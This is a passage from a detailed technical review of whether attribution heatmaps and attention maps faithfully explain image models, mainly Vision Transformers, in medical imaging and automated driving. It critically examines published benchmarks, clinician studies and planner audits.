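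Two models with a single input show the problem. Let x be the brightness of a patch, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 1 in the actual image. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs change from 0 to 1 overall, so every complete method gives the patch a score of 1 in both models. Yet darkening the patch slightly would lower model A's output and raise model B's, so a user can't predict the direction of the change from the score.

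The same ambiguity can affect many inputs at once. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy linearity, so if a model adds up a separate function of each patch, they give each patch the overall change in its own function, and the ambiguity applies to every patch.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the type of model is flexible enough to include functions that bend like model B, which neural networks easily are. The second is that the question is about the model's behaviour in a limited range around the image, so the function is free to vary between that range and the baseline.

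Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores whether brightening a patch raises or lowers the output. Under these assumptions, the rule's guaranteed success rates for models where the output rises and for models where it falls can't add up to more than 1, which is the total from tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5). A corollary applies the same limit to deciding whether a model is sensitive to a spurious feature, such as a hospital's marker.

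This is a worst-case result. The rule fails for some models, but a trained network may not be one of them. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on image networks, and the methods did about as well as chance there too.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* leaves several options open. The ambiguity can't arise in a linear model, because the output changes at the same rate everywhere. Plain gradients, by definition, correctly predict the effect of very small changes. Anyone who can run the model enough times can answer the question directly by changing the patch and observing the output. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as Grad-CAM on a Vision Transformer, though this is not evidence in their favour.

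*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a proof, checked with the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking of all the features can be both faithful and stable when some of them are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. Which of two such features ranks higher is effectively a coin toss. Averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models makes the ranking stable, but the average describes the ensemble rather than the one model a hospital uses.

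### Agreement with a radiologist's gaze

A heatmap that passes every removal test may still not show where the disease is. Suppose a model subtracts the brightness of an X-ray's background from the brightness of the lungs, to correct for exposure. The background contains no information about pneumonia, but removing it would distort the model's answer, so a faithful heatmap has to highlight it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular methods, and tests that alter pixels, for treating such features as important. This criticism is fair if the user wants to find signs of disease, but highlighting the background is correct for a developer who wants to know what the model used.

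Comparing heatmaps with human gaze raises the same issue. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) used 1,083 chest X-rays for which an eye tracker had recorded where a radiologist looked. They measured how much each heatmap overlapped with the gaze, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary correlation between the two.

| Model and heatmap method | Accuracy | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze |
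| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision Transformer, relevance | 81.3% | 0.482 | 0.16 |
| Vision Transformer with frozen layers, relevance | 73.8% | 0.653 | −0.04 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.545 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.737 | 0.35 |
| Vision Mamba, relevance | 63.6% | 0.821 | −0.01 |

Freezing most of the Vision Transformer's layers at their weights from training on ordinary photographs raised the overlap from 0.482 to 0.653 but lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 73.8%. Stefani and colleagues suggest that frozen layers might give more meaningful explanations in medicine. However, the correlation fell from 0.16 to slightly below zero, which suggests the opposite.

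Vision Mamba, a newer design that scans the patches in sequence without attention, had the lowest accuracy and the highest overlap, but its correlation with the gaze was about zero. Stefani and colleagues take this to mean that its map covered the right regions but weighted them wrongly. A map spread almost evenly over the picture could produce the same figures.

The two rows for ResNet-50 come from the same network giving the same answers, yet changing the heatmap method raised the overlap from 0.545 to 0.737. The difference can't come from what the model used. Agreement with gaze therefore measures plausibility, which here means how closely a map matches where one radiologist tends to look. Stefani and colleagues say that resembling a human doesn't make a model better, although they also call the gaze data "ground truth".

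### What a sound test contains

A hospital testing heatmaps for a Vision Transformer that reads chest X-rays should first decide what the heatmaps are for, such as finding the patches whose removal would lower the "pneumonia" score. It can then choose a test that measures this, and use a separate set of images to choose the layer, the number of groups and other options.

The test should remove patches by attention masking from the first layer on. It should remove them cumulatively in both orders and also one group at a time, because cumulative curves hide the effect of patches removed late and single removals hide redundancy. Each step has to remove enough to affect the model, or the result may be mostly noise, as with the faithfulness correlation that found no difference between 13 methods. Repeating the test with a second replacement, such as the darkest value in each image, would show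 whether the ranking depends on the replacement used.

Evaluators should compare every method with several random orders, an edge detector and the heatmap of another network of the same design. If the network's own heatmap doesn't score better than these, either the heatmap or the test has failed. Evaluators should also compare class-specific methods with one another on the same network, and keep the signs of the maps when comparing them in a randomisation check. They should report results with confidence intervals and separate right answers from wrong ones, since a radiologist needs the explanation most when the model is wrong.

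The hospital may not need a heatmap to answer a narrow question, such as whether the model uses a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray. It can mask the marker's patches in thousands of X-rays and compare the change in the model's scores with the change from masking the same number of patches elsewhere. If the marker appears in two corners, the hospital should mask both at once.

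## What medical heatmaps show, and whether they help clinicians

A hospital that does not run such tests itself has to rely on published comparisons, and two from 2025 seem to contradict each other. One ranks attention maps above Grad-CAM on medical images, while the other ranks Grad-CAM above an attention-based method. Neither measured whether heatmaps improve doctors' decisions, which requires experiments with doctors. Few such experiments have involved a Vision Transformer.

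### Experts' boxes and removed pixels

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, trained ViT-B/16 to find polyps in the colon, tumours on breast MRI, inflammation of the oesophagus, and fractures or implants on bone X-rays. For each task, they trained one model from scratch and fine-tuned three pretrained on ImageNet, one with labels and two without. Medical experts drew a box around the disease in 50 images per task.

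The study compared Grad-CAM, the last-layer attention map and the relevance method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. It used two scores: the pointing game, and how well the tightest box around the top 5% of each map overlapped with the experts' box.

Attention maps outperformed Grad-CAM for 14 of the 16 models in the pointing game and for 15 in overlap. The relevance method had the best overlap for all 12 pretrained models, although attention maps more often scored higher in the pointing game. The overlap score may penalize attention maps harshly, because a single bright spot in a corner stretches the box across the image.

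The table gives pointing-game scores for half of the models.

| Task and training | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | Attention | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colon, from scratch | 96.0% | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Colon, pretrained with labels | 99.7% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Breast MRI, from scratch | 74.6% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Breast MRI, pretrained with labels | 78.9% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
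| Oesophagus, from scratch | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Oesophagus, pretrained with labels | 85.3% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Bone, from scratch | 70.2% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Bone, pretrained with labels | 80.6% | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The pretrained colon model was almost always right, yet its attention map peaked outside the polyp in 64% of the images. Either the model recognised polyps partly from their surroundings, or the map did not show what the model used. We can't determine which by comparing the map with a box drawn by an expert. On the oesophagus, the least accurate model had the highest score, probably because the boxes were so large that almost any map would hit them.

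Chung and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They advise researchers to use exact outlines instead of boxes, and they warn that agreement with experts can mislead when a model relies on a spurious cue. They also found convincing and unconvincing examples for every method, so a few good heatmaps in a paper are weak evidence for a method.

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, used deletion and insertion tests instead of boxes. They compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on four transformers, which sorted blood cells into eight types and breast ultrasound images into normal, benign and malignant. These are their results for blood cells:

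| Model | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, rollout | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores are better for insertion. Barekatain and Glocker write that Grad-CAM did consistently better, but across both datasets it scored better in ten of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. It did better in every comparison on DINO and DeiT, but worse in three of the four on Swin. Some of the differences on ultrasound were only 0.02, and without scores for a random order it is hard to say whether either method did well.

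The two studies don't contradict each other. Chung and colleagues measured whether a map's bright areas match where experts see disease, which is a form of plausibility. Barekatain and Glocker measured whether the model's confidence depends on the highlighted pixels, which is closer to faithfulness. The attention methods they compared with Grad-CAM also differed. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout performed about equally. The evidence doesn't support a general preference for either with Vision Transformers.

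Barekatain and Glocker also suggest that hospitals should consider the quality of explanations when choosing a model, and they favour DINO because its Grad-CAM maps scored best. But deletion scores are a poor basis for choosing between networks. On ultrasound, DINO was right 80.8% of the time and Swin 89.7%, and a better deletion score doesn't justify losing that much accuracy.

In one of their examples, DINO classified a benign breast lesion as malignant with 79% confidence, and the heatmap highlighted the centre of the lesion. They infer that the model wrongly treated some feature of the lesion, such as its margins, as a sign of cancer. They may be right, but a correct diagnosis of cancer could easily produce a similar map, so a doctor could not use the map to tell that this answer was wrong.

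### Tumour cells in lymph nodes

Pathologists examine lymph nodes under a microscope to see whether breast cancer has spread. *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification* (Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues, 2025) explained a Vision Transformer used to detect tumour cells in small tiles cut from scanned slides. The slides came from CAMELYON16, a public set of 399.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
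| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.809 | 0.803 |
| Attention rollout without shortcuts | 0.845 | 0.600 |
| Attention rollout with shortcuts | 0.879 | 0.532 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.877 | 0.712 |
| RISE | 0.984 | 0.295 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.975 | 0.251 |

RISE, which scores regions by covering the image with random masks, and ViT Shapley did far better than the rest. Rahnfeld and colleagues point out that the tests somewhat favour these two methods, because the methods and the tests both hide parts of the image. The high deletion score for removing regions in random order also suggests a lot of redundancy. A tile full of tumour cells still looks like tumour after half of it has been removed. If the model relied on one cell and switched to another when the first was removed, a map that correctly highlighted the first cell would score poorly.

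An expert pathologist who viewed the maps ranked the methods similarly. ViT Shapley's maps covered the visible tumour most completely, while attention rollout put bright dots on empty background. This supports the scores, but it is one person's judgement and is evidence only that the maps look plausible.

For two of the methods, how good the maps looked did not match how well they scored. Integrated gradients picked out individual tumour cells, which looked reasonable, but its deletion score was closer to that of a random ordering than to ViT Shapley's. Including the shortcut connections in attention rollout improved both scores but made the dots on the background worse, so a pathologist choosing by eye would have picked the version that scored worse.

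ViT Shapley is also fast enough for routine use. A typical slide with cancer had 283 tumour tiles, and explaining all of them took about 14 seconds, compared with about 16 minutes for RISE on the same graphics card. Training the explainer took around three days. Rahnfeld and colleagues suggest adding such heatmaps to pathology reports to increase trust, but didn't test whether the heatmaps would improve pathologists' diagnoses.

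### Models that answer questions about X-rays

Some medical models give written answers to questions such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. In MedGemma-4B, an image encoder turns the X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 tokens. A language decoder then writes the answer, attending to these tokens and to the question. Developers often present the decoder's attention to the image as an explanation of the answer.

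Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, checked whether this attention falls on the patches that affect the answer. They greyed out one patch at a time, recorded how much the model's margin in favour of its answer fell, and correlated these drops with the attention map. The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection in which radiologists have marked findings with boxes.

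| Model | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma, base version | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 |
| Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 |
| LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model | 0.137 | 0.117 to 0.156 |

Correlations this weak mean the attention map gives almost no information about which patches mattered, not that it reliably highlights the wrong ones. On a second collection, VinDr-CXR, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. On PadChest, the mismatch was larger when Sadanandan and Behzadan counted any change in the margin, up or down, with correlations of −0.20 to −0.26 for MedGemma. Attention rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients did no better.

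Some of the mismatch could come from redundant evidence or from the grey squares. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and still found no positive correlation, so the fill is an unlikely explanation, but redundancy remains possible.

The positive figure for LLaVA-RAD is not reassuring either. The model gave the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1% of cases, so the image had hardly any influence for a heatmap to show. A radiologist who saw a heatmap over the heart would naturally assume that the model had used the image. A quick way to check, without a heatmap, would be to remove the image and ask the model again.

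Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared the maps with radiologists' markings. On PadChest, the base version of MedGemma gave less attention to the marked boxes than to boxes placed elsewhere in the same image. On CheXlocalize, where radiologists had outlined the findings in 643 cases, no heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total value inside the outlines.

Grad-CAM maps from two convolutional classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, passed the localisation checks, matching the radiologists' outlines clearly better than shuffled maps did on every measure. This shows that the checks can detect a heatmap that locates disease, but the gap between these classifiers and the vision-language models is smaller than the result suggests. One classifier's maps had only 20.9% of their value inside the outlines, so they would also have fallen below the 22% limit. Their highest point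 fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 51% for MedGemma's best maps. In an insertion test, DenseNet121 beat random order by 0.024, and the differences for the vision-language models were no larger.

Both convolutional networks passed tests of where the disease is, but Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report a correlation between Grad-CAM and the occlusion results for either one. The vision-language models failed that test most clearly.

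The audit also does not compare Vision Transformers with convolutional networks. The classifiers had learned only to detect findings on chest X-rays, whereas the vision-language models answer many kinds of questions. The audit used Grad-CAM to explain the classifiers and attention to explain most of the vision-language models. Most importantly, this attention came from the language decoder, which receives tokens that the encoder has already mixed, so low attention on the heart does not mean that the model did not use the heart region. The audit did not test the attention inside the image encoder, which corresponds to the attention maps of ViT-B/16.

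A model may also use the right region even if no heatmap shows it. The attention of CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, can't be accessed, so Sadanandan and Behzadan covered either the box a radiologist had drawn around the disease or a random area of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box reduced the model's margin much more than covering the random area. On PadChest, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The same model can therefore depend on the marked disease in one dataset but not in another.

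### What a heatmap adds to the answer

If doctors do better with a model's answer and a heatmap than with neither, the answer alone may account for the whole improvement. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the answer from that of the heatmap. They asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to read 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and decide whether each showed a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the doctors gave their own judgement, then could revise it after seeing the model's answer and again after seeing a heatmap.

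The model was a three-dimensional convolutional network. Its heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which the researchers chose from 16 methods because it did best in their tests of faithfulness to this model. This gave the study a good chance of detecting any benefit to doctors from heatmaps.

The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's answer and 88.5% with both the answer and the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). After seeing the model's answer, the doctors changed 44 of 759 decisions, 36 of them for the better. After seeing the heatmap, they changed 13, nine from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

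The model alone was right in 22 of the 25 cases (88%), and the doctors did no better with all the help available. They improved mostly by adopting the model's answers. To do better than the model, they would have had to keep their own correct judgements in the three cases it got wrong, but the heatmaps didn't help them recognise those cases. When the doctors rated how well each heatmap matched their own judgement, they gave a map for one of the model's wrong answers an average of 6.7 out of 10 and a map for one of its right answers 3.1.

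Jin and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps failed because they contained no reasons or descriptions of clinical features. A bright area on a tumour shows where the tumour is, which a neurosurgeon usually knows already. Two thirds of the participants wanted a heatmap for fewer than 30% of the scans, though they asked for one more often when they disagreed with the model.

The study can't rule out a small benefit from heatmaps. The doctors always saw the heatmap last, after they had already committed to an answer twice. The researchers also chose the number of participants to detect the effect of the model's answer, which was likely to be larger than the heatmap's. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to see heatmaps or not would be more convincing.

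### Fifty-one studies with clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. Of the 34 that measured decisions directly, it classed 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative.

That count overstates what the explanations achieved. The review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive result, but most of that rise came before they saw a heatmap. Many of the studies were also small (the median number of clinicians was ten), and the reviewers judged only eight studies to have a low risk of bias.

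*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps, and that their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they reread the images with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Some of that gain may have come from seeing the images a second time, and three radiologists are too few to show how radiologists in general would respond.

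The more rigorous studies in the review were less favourable to heatmaps. In one, 45 emergency doctors saw a model's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients with suspected Covid-19. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations and were most accurate with the simplest version. However, one study in a clinical setting found an improvement in grading narrowed neck arteries at three hospitals.

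Clinicians' opinions were much more positive than their results. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and clinicians considered them useful in 20 of 22 studies. However, the 27 ophthalmologists in one study often understood explanations less well than they thought. More trust is also an improvement only if the model is reliable, and few of the studies checked whether it was.

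### Following a model that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a computer, even against one's own correct judgement. To measure it, researchers need to include cases in which the model is wrong and score them separately.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this with a deliberately weak model, a ResNet-152 that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations in the study. In the study, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for fractures and other abnormalities in arms and hands. They saw each X-ray alone, then a Grad-CAM heatmap, and then the model's answer.

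| Cases | No help | After the heatmap | After the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model right, everyone | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong, everyone | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Model wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Model wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Seeing the model's answer improved accuracy when the answer was right and reduced it when the answer was wrong. Students lost more than twice as much accuracy as qualified radiographers when it was wrong. The heatmap alone gave no benefit when the model was right. On X-rays with an abnormality, the heatmap reduced accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%, a statistically significant drop.

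A heatmap shown without the model's answer is hard to read, because every X-ray gets bright areas whether the model considers it normal or not. This may explain some of the harm. The participants also saw only three examinations each, 43% used a phone, and they were right only about half the time without help. Rainey and colleagues found significant changes only when the model was right and when there was an abnormality, so the evidence that the model's wrong answers cause harm is only suggestive.

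Only six of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested safety directly. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed and one showed no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, even when the researchers had picked cases that it got wrong.

A larger experiment, which the reviewers describe separately, involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand instead of computing them from a model, so flaws in Grad-CAM or any other method can't explain the result. This suggests that marking a location does little to make doctors question an answer.

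Clinicians had to do more in the two positive studies. One gave them arguments for and against a diagnosis. The other showed them similar earlier cases instead of a heatmap, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think such explanations work because they make people compare alternatives. That is plausible, but the two studies had only 10 and 16 participants. The strongest study in favour of explanations by example had 118 participants, but they weren't medical experts.

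### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

The best evidence that explanations can improve diagnoses comes from a classifier that names features it detects in an image. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, trained it to tell melanomas from harmless moles and to identify features that dermatologists use to tell them apart. For each image, it gave a diagnosis, named the feature it had detected with the highest confidence and outlined the matching region.

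The researchers asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 pictures each, half of them melanomas. At first, the dermatologists saw only the classifier's diagnosis with each picture. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same pictures with the explanations added, without being told that the pictures were repeats. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013).

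With 16 pictures, the gain is less than half a picture per dermatologist. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations always came in the second round, so practice or memory could account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues consider memory unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but the study had no group that read the pictures twice without explanations, which would have settled the question. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which displayed every feature the classifier had predicted, found no significant gain over showing the diagnosis alone.

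The improvement doesn't show that the explanations were faithful either. The classifier predicts the diagnosis and the features through separate output layers, so a feature it predicts could have had little effect on its diagnosis. The explanation might still help a dermatologist by reminding them to check that feature.

### How much of this applies to Vision Transformers

None of these three experiments is known to have tested a Vision Transformer. The neurosurgeons and radiographers used convolutional networks. Chanda and colleagues don't name their classifier's architecture, only that of the ResNet50 they compared it with. Of the 51 studies in the review, 20 used Grad-CAM and only two used attention maps, and the reviewers draw no separate conclusion about those two. The pathologist compared heatmaps for the lymph node model but did not use them to diagnose anyone.

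The findings about doctors probably carry over in part to Vision Transformers. A coloured overlay looks much the same whichever network produced it. The neurosurgeons' main difficulty was that the overlay marked a place with no reason attached, and a Vision Transformer's overlay would have the same problem. There is also no obvious reason why doctors would resist a transformer's wrong answers any better.

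The findings about particular heatmap methods carry over less well to Vision Transformers. Jin and colleagues chose SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful method for their convolutional network, but a method's ranking on one network is weak evidence of its ranking on another. A hospital that wanted to show heatmaps from a Vision Transformer would first have to check their faithfulness on that model. It could then randomly assign doctors to see the model's answers with or without heatmaps, and include enough wrong answers to measure whether the heatmaps help doctors reject them.

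## Attention as an explanation in automated driving

Two years before the dispute over attention in text models, *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) tested whether a driving model's steering depended on the regions it attended to. The model was a small convolutional network that turned video from a front camera into steering commands. It divided each frame into 200 cells, and an attention layer gave each cell a weight.

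Kim and Canny grouped the highly weighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. On two sets of real driving video, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, and they removed these from the attention map. They had expected some spurious blobs because an attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers determine whether it does.

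Their filter can also remove too much, because blacking out one blob at a time misses redundant evidence, such as the lines on either side of a lane.

### Where attention sits in a driving system

Attention can operate on camera images, on a combined view of the scene, or on the plan for the next few seconds. An attention map from one of these stages doesn't explain the others.

*Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) describes a system that uses attention throughout. A Vision Transformer encodes the front camera's image as 256 patch tokens, and a Swin model encodes an overhead map 25 metres across. Tokens for the next point on the route attend to both, and a language model uses the result to set the steering and speed. Patapati and colleagues call this transparent, but they did not test whether the patches that received the most attention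 affected the steering.

SpatialDETR combines images from six cameras around the car. It starts with a set of object queries, vectors that each come to represent one possible object. Over six layers, the queries attend to features that a convolutional network has extracted from all the images, and the model turns each query into a labelled 3D box. Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023) drew the queries' attention over the images in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*. Different layers attended to different parts of a pedestrian's body, so they took the highest weight from any layer and head. In masking tests, these maps did about as well as attention weighted by gradients. Last-layer attention did worse, though still better than a random map.

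That is good evidence that attention can locate what a detector uses. But an attention map over a pedestrian only helps explain why the system detected a pedestrian. To find out whether the pedestrian made the car brake, an analyst has to examine the planner.

### What engineers and investigators can do with an explanation

Kim and Canny wanted explanations for passengers, insurers, police and developers. A passenger has no time to use an explanation in an emergency, since a vehicle must react within roughly 100 milliseconds to avoid a collision, according to Patapati and colleagues. An investigator can replay the sensor data if the car stored it, but the recorder required by UN rules logs only events such as take-over requests. A developer can respond to an explanation by changing the model or its training data.

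*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) shows what developers can learn this way. PlanT 2.0 is a transformer that plans a car's path in the driving simulator CARLA. It receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so the researchers could move or delete an object without editing a picture. When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site blocked its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the construction sign, it did not react. The researchers blame the lack of variety among CARLA's obstacles and recommend more varied training data.

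They found this shortcut by changing the scene, without a heatmap. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) warns that a heatmap may not satisfy an engineer who is developing a steering system.

### Attention and relevance in 80,000 scenes

*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) describes several driving transformers that display attention weights to show which tokens influenced a decision. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) tests this use of attention on PlanT 2.0.

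PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and it learned to imitate a rule-based driver from about 500,000 simulated scenes. Each nearby object is one token that encodes its position, heading and type. Other tokens represent the road layout, the speed limit and the route. The model outputs a path for steering and a series of timed positions that determine the car's speed.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used more than 80,000 scenes from two CARLA towns. They removed one object at a time, ran the planner again and calculated the object's relevance:

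R = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, average shift of planned path / 1.5 m)

An object counted as relevant if R was greater than 1. The thresholds are high because PlanT's output depends on the order in which it receives the objects. Shuffling the list changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s in about 1% of cases.

The researchers then calculated the attention from the speed and path outputs to each object, using the last layer alone, the sum over all layers and heads, or attention rollout. They ranked the objects by attention and treated those before the first sharp drop as relevant. For example, if the scores are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.10 and the cut-off ratio is 2, the first two objects count as relevant because 0.38 is more than twice 0.10. The method selects at least one object in nearly every scene with a cut-off of 1.1, but may select none with a higher cut-off.

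The table shows results for the summed attention. Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention picked, and precision is the share of picked objects that were relevant.

| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object picked | Precision, two objects picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | – | 27.9% | 25.8% |
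| Straight road, several lanes each way | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes each way | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

The recall figures use a cut-off of 1.1 and the precision figures a cut-off of 2, so no single setting achieved both. Attention usually found the object that mattered when there was only one, and about half of them when there were two. On straight roads, roughly three quarters of the objects it picked had no effect above the cut-off.

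Last-layer attention had the lowest recall and precision at every cut-off. Rollout was more precise than the sum but missed more relevant objects.

Attention tended to pick the vehicle directly ahead, perhaps because the rule-based driver that PlanT imitates adjusts its speed to that vehicle. This works on a simple road, but in one intersection scene attention picked a vehicle ahead that was already leaving and missed another that was crossing the car's path. Much of the high recall may come from this tendency, so it would be useful to compare attention with a rule that always picks the vehicle ahead.

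The low precision is partly due to how the test defines relevance. An object that slows the car by 1.5 m/s counts as irrelevant, as do two pedestrians crossing side by side if the car would brake for either one. The missed objects are stronger evidence against attention, since removing any one of them changed the plan by more than the threshold.

Earlier work on the original PlanT was more favourable to attention as an explanation. Its developers let a rule-based driver react only to the object with the most attention and checked whether the driver avoided collisions. This tests whether PlanT gives the most attention to dangerous objects, which may not be the objects that changed its plan.

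### From whole objects to image patches

PlanT 2.0 is not a Vision Transformer, because its tokens are whole objects rather than image patches. CARLA gives it the exact position of every object, so the study can't show what happens when a camera-based system fails to detect a pedestrian. The percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to Vision Transformers.

The reasons for doubting attention also apply to Vision Transformers. Both kinds of model mix tokens over many layers, and their attention weights leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. Object tokens should also be an easier case for attention, because each one starts as a single identifiable thing and can be deleted without leaving a black square in the input. In a Vision Transformer, a pedestrian may cover several patches, and information about the pedestrian can spread into background tokens. Attention over patches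 is therefore unlikely to be a better guide to a planner's decisions than attention over object tokens, but this would need testing on a camera-based planner.

SpatialDETR's good results are consistent with this, because its maps only had to locate objects the model had detected. For driving decisions, *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) shows examples in which attention maps missed the cause of the model's behaviour.

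Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested only methods fast enough to run while driving. They left out methods that weight attention by gradients, which might have done better.

### Heatmaps that predict bad plans

A heatmap may look different when a decision is dangerous, even if it doesn't explain the decision well. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in three planners (BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD) that turn images from six cameras directly into a planned path.

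They divided the images into small regions and searched for the regions that best accounted for the path. If y is the original path, a set of regions S gets the score

F(S) = a‖y(without S) − y‖ − b‖y(only S) − y‖

where a and b are weights. The score is high if removing S changes the path a lot and keeping only S changes it little. The search adds regions one by one, and each region's importance is the amount by which it raises the score. Because the method needs only the planner's inputs and outputs, it doesn't depend on attention weights.

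Yang and colleagues summarised each heatmap in three numbers: how widely importance was spread over all six images, how widely it was spread within each, and how unevenly it was divided among the cameras. They reasoned that a planner relying on one small area or one camera would be easier to mislead.

The test used 150 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of real drives. The two measures of risk were the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one, and whether the planned path would have hit something. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

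| Planner | Correlation with path error | Collision AUC | Collision AUC with RISE heatmaps | Collision AUC from object layout alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BridgeAD | 0.310 | 0.768 | 0.642 | 0.611 |
| UniAD | 0.299 | 0.770 | 0.651 | 0.552 |
| GenAD | 0.307 | 0.765 | 0.728 | 0.635 |

The average AUC was also 0.77 on scenes the researchers left out when fitting their prediction. When they flagged the tenth of these new cases they predicted to be riskiest, they caught 40% to 42% of the tenth with the largest path errors, whereas random flagging would catch 10%.

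Some of this signal may come from simpler facts about the scene. For UniAD, the car's speed alone correlated with path error at 0.399, compared with 0.299 for the heatmaps. Combining the heatmaps with speed and nine other scene measurements raised the correlation to 0.478, so the heatmaps added information. For GenAD, the same ten measurements together predicted collisions slightly worse than chance (0.477), although speed alone reached 0.648. The model that combined the ten measurements was probably a poor fit, so outperforming it means little.

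The figures also don't confirm that relying on a small area is dangerous. Yang and colleagues aligned the signs so that a higher value always means more risk, so readers can't tell whether the bad plans followed narrow or wide reliance.

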